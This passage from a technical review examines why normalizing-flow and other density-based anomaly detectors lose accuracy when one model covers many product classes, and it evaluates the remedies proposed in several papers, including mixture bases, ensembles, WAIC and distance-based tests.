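1. A pretrained image network, whose weights stay fixed, turns each photograph into a grid of feature vectors, one for each small patch.
2. A flow learns by maximum likelihood to map the feature vectors of normal photographs to a standard Gaussian.
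3. At test time, the flow computes the log-density of each feature vector, and a low value gives the patch a high anomaly score.
4. The system enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the photograph, which shows where the defect is. The highest score can serve as the score for the whole photograph.

The usual benchmark, MVTec AD, has 5,354 photographs of 15 products, including ten objects such as screws and five textures such as carpet. VisA has 12 products, some with more complicated structure. Researchers report one AUROC for whole photographs (detection) and one for pixels (localization).

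Both figures can overstate how well the detector works. Researchers usually compute the AUROC for each product separately and then average, which in effect gives each product its own threshold. *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment* (2024) reports noticeably lower scores when all products are tested together. Localization AUROC can also be misleading because most pixels are normal. In one benchmark in *Dual Prototype-Conditioned Diffusion Model for Scalable Multi-Class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), the best method had a mean localization AUROC of 99.1% but an average precision of only 49.2%. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged pixels that are defective, averaged over thresholds.

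### What happens when one model has to cover all products

Yao and colleagues compared the two arrangements for two flows, CFLOW and FastFlow. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison for a third, MSFlow, in *VQ-Flow*. All three flows have a single Gaussian base. The table also includes PaDiM, which fits a plain Gaussian to the features, and three detectors that learn no density. MKD compares a trained network with a fixed one, DRAEM learns to repair artificially damaged images, and PatchCore compares features with stored normal ones. The entries are detection and localization AUROCs on MVTec AD, in percent.

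| Detector | Density model | One model per product | One model for all | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM | Gaussian | 95.5 / 97.4 | 84.2 / 89.5 | Yao and colleagues |
| CFLOW | Flow | 98.3 / 98.6 | 89.0 / 94.0 | Yao and colleagues |
| FastFlow | Flow | 99.4 / 98.5 | 91.8 / 96.0 | Yao and colleagues |
| MSFlow | Flow | 99.7 / 98.8 | 97.3 / 97.1 | Zhou and colleagues |
| MKD | None | 87.8 / 90.7 | 81.9 / 84.9 | Yao and colleagues |
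| DRAEM | None | 98.0 / 97.3 | 88.1 / 87.2 | Yao and colleagues |
| PatchCore | None | 99.1 / 98.1 | 96.4 / 95.7 | Zhou and colleagues |

Every detector gets worse, but the drop in detection on MVTec AD ranges from 2.4 to 9.3 points across the three flows. All three use the same base distribution and are tested on the same products, so the network and the features must matter a great deal. On VisA, MSFlow's detection falls from 95.2% to 93.1%, while its localization rises from 97.8% to 98.3%.

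The losses are also spread differently across products. In averages of the published scores, CFLOW's detection score hardly changes on the five textures (98.7% to 98.3%) but drops from 98.0% to 84.4% on the ten objects. FastFlow loses about 6 points on textures and 8 on objects. Screws are the worst case for both flows, with CFLOW's score falling from 99.7% to 59.5%, not far above chance.

Two groups have measured a drop for single-Gaussian flows, but they tested different flows, so neither has reproduced the other's figures. Yao and colleagues ran the older detectors on mixed products themselves, using published code. Both groups also proposed replacements for the methods they tested, so they had less reason to tune the older methods for the new task.

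### Replacing the single Gaussian

Yao and colleagues call their method HGAD. Its base distribution has a separate Gaussian for each product y:

> p(z) = Σ_y w_y N(z; μ_y, I)

Training learns the centres μ_y and the weights w_y together with the flow. The centres could end up in the same place, so training adds another loss, essentially the one used to train a classifier, which is lower when the product is easier to identify from the base point. Each product also has ten centres of its own, because its normal examples can differ.

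HGAD reaches 98.4% detection and 97.9% localization on MVTec AD with one model for all products. CFLOW, using 15 separate models, has about the same detection score (98.3%), but its localization score is 0.7 points higher. On VisA, HGAD reaches 97.1% detection, compared with 88.0% for CFLOW and 77.2% for FastFlow when each is also trained on all products at once. These are the developers' own results, averaged over three random seeds.

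The next table shows how the scores change as parts are added.

| Base and training | Detection | Localization |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 89.0 | 94.0 |
| Several fixed centres | 93.1 | 95.8 |
| Learned mixture, one Gaussian per product | 94.5 | 96.7 |
| The same, with the loss that separates products | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| The same, with ten centres per product | 97.7 | 97.6 |
| The same, with the separating loss weighted ten times as heavily | 98.4 | 97.9 |

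Replacing the single Gaussian with fixed centres brings the largest gain, but the change of base distribution may not explain all of it. The first row has exactly the same scores as the CFLOW run in the main comparison, and if it is that run, the first step probably includes other changes too. Yao and colleagues say that HGAD has the same architecture as CFLOW and adds only the centres as learnable parameters, but they list 30.8 million parameters for HGAD and 24.7 million for CFLOW. For the 150 centres to account for the difference, each would need about 40,000 coordinates, far more than a feature vector normally has.

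HGAD also changes the anomaly score. It combines the log-density with an entropy, computed from each product's responsibility r_y for the base point:

> H(z) = −Σ_y r_y log r_y

The entropy is near zero when the point is much closer to one product's centre than to any other, and high when it is about equally close to several. With the setup that scores 97.7% in the table, the log-density alone gives 94.4% detection and the entropy alone gives 96.6%. About 3.3 of the 8.7 points gained over the single Gaussian therefore depend on adding the entropy to the score, not on the mixture density.

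Even the log-density part of the score uses the product label, which CFLOW's score does not. It uses only the centres for the product in the photograph, so being near another product's centre does not raise a patch's density. The product on a production line is usually known, and Yao and colleagues suggest clustering the images first if it is not. But an engineer who has the labels could also train 15 separate flows, so HGAD's main advantage is that it needs only one model.

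### Separating the base from other changes

VQ-Flow builds on MSFlow and needs no product labels. It assigns each image to the nearest of 32 learned prototypes, much as k-means would. That prototype is an extra input to the flow and also determines the mean and variance of the Gaussian to which the flow maps the image's features.

Zhou and colleagues tested the two uses one after the other. With one Gaussian base, adding the prototype as an input raised detection from 97.5% to 98.5% and localization from 97.4% to 97.8%. Giving each prototype its own Gaussian raised these to 99.1% and 97.9%. The full method, which also encodes finer patterns and their position, reached 99.5% and 98.3%. The mixture base accounted for about 0.6 of the 2.0 points gained in detection and 0.1 of the 0.9 in localization.

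This split does not measure the effect of removing density between clusters, because adding the prototype as an input can remove it too. A flow that receives the prototype can use a different map for each group of images, so it doesn't have to connect the groups, even with one Gaussian base. If this is why the prototype helped, the later gain from separate Gaussians needs another explanation.

On MVTec AD, detection and localization changed only slightly between 8 and 64 prototypes. The dataset has 15 products, so with 8 prototypes some products must share one. If the gain came from matching each product with its own mode, 8 prototypes should have been clearly worse. However, the feature network may produce similar features for some products, in which case the data have fewer clusters than products.

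The method failed, with detection falling to 53.5%, when it computed the Gaussian's mean and variance directly from the image's features without first sorting them into prototypes. A plausible reason is that a damaged image can then shift its target towards itself, whereas a fixed set of prototypes limits how far the target can move.

Newer methods continue in several directions:

- *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) also maps normal features to a Gaussian mixture, but learns the map as a continuous movement over time and has a few known anomalies to train on. It chooses the starting mixture from the data, because the mixture and the flow depend on each other and are hard to train together.
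- *ResAD++* (2025) keeps one Gaussian for normal data and instead changes the features. It works with residuals, the differences between features and matching normal ones. Subtraction should bring the products' clusters together and so leave less of a gap to fill.
- Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) share one frozen flow between products and add a small trained adapter for each. They report 98.4% detection on MVTec AD and 93.0% on VisA for this method, DeCoFlow.

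As with HGAD and VQ-Flow, the DeCoFlow figures are the developers' own.

### Where the missed defects lie

Yao and colleagues write that even anomalies that fall within the mixture "are usually in the low-density regions" between the products' centres, but they do not measure this. Their evidence is a set of histograms in which the log-densities of normal and defective features overlap for the single-Gaussian flow and separate better for HGAD. Log-densities alone cannot show whether a feature lies between two products or just outside its own product's cluster.

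HGAD's entropy score comes closest to measuring position, since it is highest between centres. Its good result suggests that many defects move towards the boundary between products in HGAD's base. But training with labels had pulled the classes apart there, as with Kamoi and Kobayashi's digits, so an unusual patch can fall between two products in the base without lying between them in the original features.

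Most patches of a scratched bottle still look like those of a normal bottle, and the damaged ones need not look like a mix of bottle and carpet. A joint model could miss them for at least two other reasons.

A damaged patch of one product may look like a normal patch of another. Its density is high even under the true distribution of all products together, so only a detector that uses the product label can flag it. A product that varies a lot can also make a shared model more tolerant of defects in other products. Suppose one product varies along some feature with variance 1 and another, equally common one with variance 9. A single Gaussian fitted to both averages these into a within-product variance of 5. A defect five standard deviations from normal for the first product is then only 2.2 standard deviations away under the shared Gaussian, even though it does not lie between the two clusters.

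Yao and colleagues offer a different explanation, "homogeneous mapping". They argue that a flow with one Gaussian base can ignore the differences between products and send all features, normal or not, to nearly the same base point. In their analysis of a single layer, the flow does this by multiplying features by e^s with s going to minus infinity. This leaves out the Jacobian term. For one coordinate with mean square v, the average loss is, up to a constant,

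> ½ v e^(2s) − s

which is lowest at e^(2s) = 1/v and grows without limit as s goes to minus infinity. Maximum likelihood would therefore push the flow away from this solution.

Their training curves are more informative. FastFlow's detection on mixed products dropped severely after a period of training, while its loss kept falling and its log-densities became very large. A bridge between clusters should become fainter as the flow fits the training data better, so it does not explain why detection got worse late in training. The base density has a maximum, so if the log-density keeps rising, the increase must eventually come from the Jacobian term. The flow would then be concentrating probability in ever smaller volumes of the feature space. Features of defects could also fall in these volumes if they differ from normal features only in directions the flow has become insensitive to, but nobody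 has tested this.

A second comparison also suggests that gaps are only part of the explanation. Yao and colleagues pooled four data sets into one with 40 products. The middle column of the table shows each detector's average score on the four data sets, weighted by the number of products.

| Detector | Detection, four data sets separately | Detection, all 40 products together |
|---|---|---|
| PaDiM (one Gaussian) | 84.0 | 79.0 |
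| CFLOW | 84.7 | 55.7 |
| FastFlow | 81.5 | 57.2 |
| DRAEM (no density) | 84.0 | 66.4 |
| HGAD | 94.9 | 93.5 |

PaDiM lost 5 points and the two flows lost 24 to 29. If density in the gaps had caused the collapse, PaDiM's single Gaussian should have lost the most. PaDiM had already lost 11 points on MVTec AD when it went from one product to 15, so filled gaps may still explain part of that drop.

Mixing products causes problems even for detectors that do not learn a density and so cannot put probability in the gaps between clusters. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes how networks that learn to reconstruct normal images can start to copy any input, including defects, when the normal images are too varied. Its method, UniAD, counters this and reaches 96.5% detection with one model for all products. SimpleNet, which trains a network to tell normal features from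 artificial anomalies, also does poorly on mixed products, according to *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024). *Continuous Memory Representation for Anomaly Detection* (2024) attributes such losses generally to the greater complexity of the data.

Density between clusters would be more likely to hide an anomaly that is a new kind of object. Zhou and colleagues also trained on five CIFAR-10 classes at a time and treated the other five as anomalies. MSFlow's mean AUROC was 69.1%, and VQ-Flow's was 88.6%. For this test, VQ-Flow used only the features that best capture what an image shows, so some of the gain may come from that choice rather than from the prototypes or the mixture base.

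The mixture test proposed earlier for the CIFAR-10 classes would be easy to run on factory data, because the 15 single-product flows already exist. The test would average their densities and score every patch without using its label. If the mixture misses as many defects as the joint flow, bridges are not the main problem, and the missed defects probably resemble normal parts of other products. If it catches most of the defects that the joint flow misses, joint training has added density where it should not be. Measuring how far these newly caught patches lie from each product's normal features would show whether that density was between the clusters.

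## Testing against several models, or against the training data

A mixture of single-product models avoids density between products, but someone has to sort the data first. Laine and Tomlin proposed a repair that needs no labels:

1. Train K density models by maximum likelihood, each from a different random start.
2. Estimate the entropy h_k of each model.
3. Accept a batch of n inputs only if it is typical under every model:

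> max over k: | −(1/n) Σᵢ log q_k(xᵢ) − h_k | < ε

They call the set of batches that meet this condition the multi-typical set.

The experiment used the five models that had merged many of the 20 clusters. Each model generated 1,000 samples, and every sample that was not typical of all five models was discarded. Of the 5,000 samples, 39.9% remained, and 94.8% of these were typical of the true distribution, compared with 95.3% of samples drawn from the true distribution itself.

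About 62% of the models' samples had been atypical of the true distribution. The new figures imply that about 2% of all samples were atypical and still passed, so the ensemble rejected about 97% of the atypical samples.

### Why it works when merges are random

Suppose, as in the earlier rough account, that each cluster is captured by one of 20 components at random. If one model merges two clusters, a second model has a 1-in-20 chance of merging them too. On average, each model merges 9.5 of the 190 possible pairs, and two models share only about half a merged pair. The chance that all five models merge any one pair in common is about 6 in 100,000. For an input between two clusters, at least one model is therefore very likely to keep those clusters apart.

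The overlap table supports this. On average, 38% of a model's samples are typical of the true distribution. If a second model accepts all of those and one twentieth of the rest, it should accept about 41%. The four models other than Model 2, which has an unusually wide band, accept 42% of samples from other models. All five together still accept 39.9%, so most of the benefit comes from adding one good second model.

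### False alarms

Laine and Tomlin report that 96.6% of true samples lie in the multi-typical set. This cannot be right if the thresholds are the same as in their overlap table. A sample has to pass all five tests, so the ensemble cannot accept a larger share of true samples than any single model does, and Model 2 accepts only 93.2%. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap unless they used few samples. They may have used wider bands for the ensemble, in which case the table's thresholds would not reproduce the other results exactly either.

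With the table's thresholds, the false-alarm rate must lie between 6.8% and 27.1%. It is lowest if the other models reject only true samples that Model 2 also rejects, and highest if no two models reject the same sample. If the rejections were independent, it would be 24%. Adding a model can raise the rate but never lower it.

An engineer can control this by calibrating the ensemble as one test. The engineer divides each model's deviation by the width of that model's band, takes the largest result, and sets the threshold on held-out normal data. With five independent deviations, each band has to widen from 1.96 to 2.57 standard deviations to keep false alarms at 5%. In 100 dimensions, this is a change from about 13.9 to 18.2 nats, enough to include the point that lies 16.8 nats from the entropy in the two-cluster example. The deviations are usually correlated, since a noisy input tends to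 be unlikely under every model, so the bands should need to widen less than this.

### What the theorems prove

Laine and Tomlin support the method with two theorems. Theorem 2 states that if every model is close enough to the truth in forward KL divergence, the typical sets of the truth and of all the models have some volume in common. For K models, one of its conditions is

> (1/4ε) log[ (1 − 2ε) / ((K − 1)/K + ε) ] > n

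With five models and single inputs, this holds only if ε is below about 0.03 nats, but the experiment used a band of roughly 14 nats.

Larger batches do not make the theorem apply to the experiment. The condition requires ε to be below 0.056/n, and the proof also needs the band to contain at least a fraction 1 − ε of normal batches. The average negative log-density of a batch from a 100-dimensional Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 7.1/√n nats, so no batch size meets both requirements.

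According to Theorem 3, the typical sets of two models overlap little if the KL divergence between the models is large enough. For single inputs, the theorem's condition makes sense only when ε is below about 0.24 nats, so the theorem again does not apply to the experiment.

Even when both theorems apply, the multi-typical set need not lie almost entirely inside the true typical set, although Laine and Tomlin conclude that it must. In the earlier example of two clusters that differ on 100 axes, the merged component's typical set had about 2.4 million times the volume of the true one. If two such models shared only 1% of their typical sets, the shared region would still have 24,000 times the volume of the true typical set. Laine and Tomlin present the theorems as motivation, not as a guide to choosing ε and n, so the evidence for the method is their experiment, which used one synthetic distribution.

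### Errors that every model shares

Training several models from different random starting values helps only if the models make different errors. A single Gaussian fitted to two clusters has the same best fit from every start, so an ensemble of a hundred such models accepts the same points as one model. A flow with a Gaussian base and a limited slope has to leave probability between two clusters whatever its starting values. With three or more clusters, different models might leave probability in different gaps, but two clusters have only one gap between them.

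Mixtures can also repeat their errors from run to run. Close clusters are more likely to merge than distant ones, so the figure of 1 in 20 is too low for them. If a pair merges in half of all runs, all five models merge it 3% of the time. If it merges in 90% of runs, all five merge it 59% of the time. Better seeding reduces merges but may make the remaining ones more alike across runs.

The ensemble also has the same weakness as typicality tests in high dimensions. Five copies of a perfect model of the clusters at ±6 would flag only 7% of single in-between points at d = 3,072.

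### Averaging log-densities instead

An earlier ensemble method averages the models' log-densities and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, used the score

> WAIC(x) = mean over k of log q_k(x) − variance over k of log q_k(x)

and treated inputs with low scores as anomalies. WAIC stands for the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to correct for overfitting. The original theory averages over draws from a Bayesian posterior. Choi and colleagues replaced these with five networks trained on the same data from different starting values.

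Averaging makes points between clusters harder to detect. If only one of five models keeps two clusters apart, a drop of 30 nats in that model's log-likelihood lowers the average by only 6. The variance term adds a penalty of 144, but it also penalizes normal data.

Suppose the data contain several pairs of clusters like the pair that differs on 100 axes, and two of the five models merge one pair. The WAIC score of normal points in that pair falls by about 6 nats because their average log-density is lower, and by about 57 more because of the variance penalty. Points that mix the coordinates of another pair, which all five models keep separate, lose about 31 nats in every model and incur no variance penalty. WAIC therefore ranks the normal points as more anomalous than the mixed ones. The multi-typical test should still flag most of the mixed points, because it compares each model's log-density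 with that model's own entropy.

The published results are mixed. These are the AUROCs that Choi and colleagues report, in percent:

| Model and training data | Anomalies | One model | WAIC, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 7.5 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA) | 75.6 | 99.7 |
| VAE, clothing | Digits | 42.3 | 76.6 |
| VAE, clothing | Letters (NotMNIST) | 92.0 | 98.7 |
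| VAE, card payments | Fraudulent payments | 94.6 | 94.7 |

The perfect score on house numbers surprised Choi and colleagues. They had shown on simple Gaussians that WAIC, like the likelihood, is highest at the centre, so it should miss inputs whose density is too high. They attribute the score to the log-densities of house numbers, which vary a lot between training runs.

Others have not reproduced the result. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the WAIC scores of house numbers overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or exceeded them. Two later papers, *Forte* and *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, list an AUROC of 14.3% for WAIC on the same pair. Their WAIC figures for CIFAR-10 agree to the last digit, so they probably come from one experiment and count as one failed replication. Even if WAIC reliably detected house numbers,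 that would be little evidence that it detects points between clusters, because filled gaps explain very little of the failure on house numbers.

### Distance to the training data

A test can avoid using the model's density by measuring how far an input lies from the training points. In low dimensions this easily catches points between clusters, because even the nearest training point is far away.

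In high dimensions, the result depends on how the clusters differ. For the two clusters at ±6 on one axis, the squared distance between two points in the same cluster averages 2d. The squared distance from an in-between point to a point in either cluster averages 2d + 35. Noise in the test input alone makes its squared distances vary by about √(2d), which is 14 at d = 100 and 78 at d = 3,072. Distance is therefore useful at 100 dimensions but nearly useless at 3,072, and much the same is true of a typicality test with the true density.

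Distance detects points that mix coordinates from two clusters much better than a merged model does. Their squared distance to either cluster averages 272 instead of 200, a difference about five times the same noise. Using the nearest training point instead of the average narrows the difference, but it remains large with 10,000 points per cluster.

A fixed distance limit causes problems when some clusters are much wider than others, because normal points in the wide cluster are far apart. A limit loose enough for them may also accept points well outside the narrow cluster. Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024), in *Forte*, use local distances instead. They draw a ball around each of m reference points, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the others, and compute four numbers for each test input:

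- **Precision** is 1 if the input lies in at least one reference ball and 0 otherwise.
- **Density** is the number of reference balls that contain the input, divided by km.
- **Recall** is the share of reference points inside the input's own ball, which reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the test inputs.
- **Coverage** is 1 if the input's own ball contains a reference point and 0 otherwise.

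Forte then fits a simple density model, or a one-class classifier, to these numbers on normal data and flags inputs whose numbers are unusual.

Precision and density are the useful measures for a single in-between point. Its neighbours among the test inputs all lie in the clusters, so its own ball is large and contains about as many reference points as a normal input's, which makes its recall and coverage look ordinary. If many in-between points arrive together, their balls are small and contain no reference points, so recall and coverage reveal them too.

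Precision is sensitive to outliers in the training data. If one stray training point lies in the middle of the gap, its ball reaches the clusters, so every input inside that ball gets a precision of 1. Density is more robust because it counts the balls that contain an input, and one ball adds little to that count.

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) apply the method to text to detect harmful prompts. They prove that if a share α of the test inputs falls where normal data never occur, average precision tends to 1 − α as the reference set grows. The theorem covers strictly empty gaps. It gives no guarantee for Gaussian clusters, which have some density everywhere, although the test can still work on them with a finite reference set.

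### When pretrained features reveal the gap, and when they hide it

Forte measures these distances in the outputs of three pretrained image networks. CLIP learned from images with captions, while ViT-MSN and DINOv2 learned from images alone. Their outputs discard much of the pixel noise that hides points between clusters. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as anomalies, Forte reached an AUROC of 97.6%, compared with 52.0% for a single flow's likelihood. Forte did much worse (68.3%) on photographs that an image generator had altered only slightly.

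Another of its experiments comes closer to testing points between clusters. The normal data were ten kinds of vehicle, such as ambulances, limousines and jeeps, and the anomalies were other vehicles, such as fire engines and tow trucks. A tow truck plausibly resembles several of the normal classes. The AUROC was 91.2% with all three networks and between 82.6% and 88.8% with a single network. The paper lists minivans among both the normal and the anomalous classes. If that is accurate and the eight anomalous classes are equally large, even a perfect detector would reach only about 94%.

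Good results on such benchmarks do not prove that a test catches points between clusters. *Scaling Pretrained Representations* compares a local test with a single Gaussian fitted to the features of all normal images, using features from DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, both had an AUROC of 0.864 with the smallest network. With the largest, the Gaussian reached 0.970 and the local test 0.969. On harder pairs built from ImageNet, the two averaged 0.887 and 0.882 with the largest network.

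A single Gaussian accepts anything near the middle of all the classes. If many anomalies lay there, the Gaussian should have done much worse than the local test. The paper reports that anomalies move outward from the centre as the network grows, so most of them probably don't lie between classes in these features. Some may still lie between classes along the directions in which the classes differ but stand out along other directions, where a Gaussian with a full covariance can detect them.

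Features can also create gaps. *Trust The Typical* cites earlier work on language models in which pretrained features formed one clean cluster per domain. Fine-tuning the network for a specific task broke these clusters into smaller ones, and anomalies fell into the gaps between them. A single Gaussian would accept such anomalies, but a nearest-neighbour test could still flag them if the gaps are wider than the usual spacing between normal points.

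No test on the features works if the features leave out what makes an input anomalous. Choi and colleagues describe a classifier that solves its task using only the first pixel of an image, so any input with an ordinary first pixel looks normal. A less extreme example is the feature tanh(10x₁), which separates the two clusters at ±6 too sharply. It maps the clusters to −1 and +1, but it also maps every point with |x₁| above 0.3 to within 0.5% of one of these values, so most of the gap ends up almost on top of the clusters.

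### Checking a model by sampling from it

An engineer who wants to keep a density test can check for misplaced probability before using it. The check compares the model's samples with held-out normal data:

1. Find the distance from each held-out point to the nearest training point.
2. Draw an equal number of samples from the model and find the same distance for each.
3. Compare the two sets of distances. If the model's samples lie systematically farther away, the model puts probability where data rarely occur.
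4. Run the anomaly test on the most distant samples. Any that pass are examples of inputs it would wrongly accept.

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, turned this comparison into a formal test. They wanted to find models that copy their training data, whose samples lie too close to it. The same statistic reveals samples that lie too far away. It counts the pairs in which a model sample is farther from the training data than a held-out point. With m model samples and n held-out points, the count U should be close to half of all pairs, and

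> Z = (U − mn/2) / √( mn(m + n + 1)/12 )

is approximately standard normal if the model is right. A Z far above zero means that the samples are too far from the training data.

Errors can cancel in this comparison, for example when a model copies training data in one region and spreads too widely in another. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the space into cells with k-means and compute Z in each. For a VAE trained on handwritten digits, Z was −8.5 in one cell and +3.3 in another.

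The check can succeed where tests of single inputs fail, because the engineer can draw as many samples as needed. For the Gaussian fitted to the clusters at ±6, the average squared distance to the nearer cluster centre is about 14 higher for model samples than for normal data. At d = 3,072, that difference is far too small to notice for one input, but it is about 12 standard errors when comparing the averages of 10,000 samples and 10,000 held-out points.

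Small amounts of misplaced probability are harder to find. If 2.4% of a flow's samples lie in the gap, farther from the training data than any held-out point, 10,000 samples give a Z of only about 2.9. Counting the samples at extreme distances works better. About 10 of the 10,000 should lie beyond the distance that 99.9% of held-out points stay within, and here about 250 would. A diffusion model that puts 0.005% of its samples in the gaps would produce only five there in 100,000. Even less probability can make a density test fail. In the earlier example, one millionth of the probability brought the gap inside the typical band at d = 100.

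For such cases the engineer can construct points between clusters and score them directly. One way is to take a held-out point from one cluster and shift it by half the difference between the two cluster centres, which moves it into the gap and leaves its noise unchanged. This is better than averaging two training points from different clusters, which halves the variance of the noise and so makes the point's density too high for reasons unrelated to the gap. Shifting works for sensor readings and features, but a shifted photograph may not resemble anything that could occur. The share of shifted points that the test accepts estimates how often it would miss anomalies of this kind.
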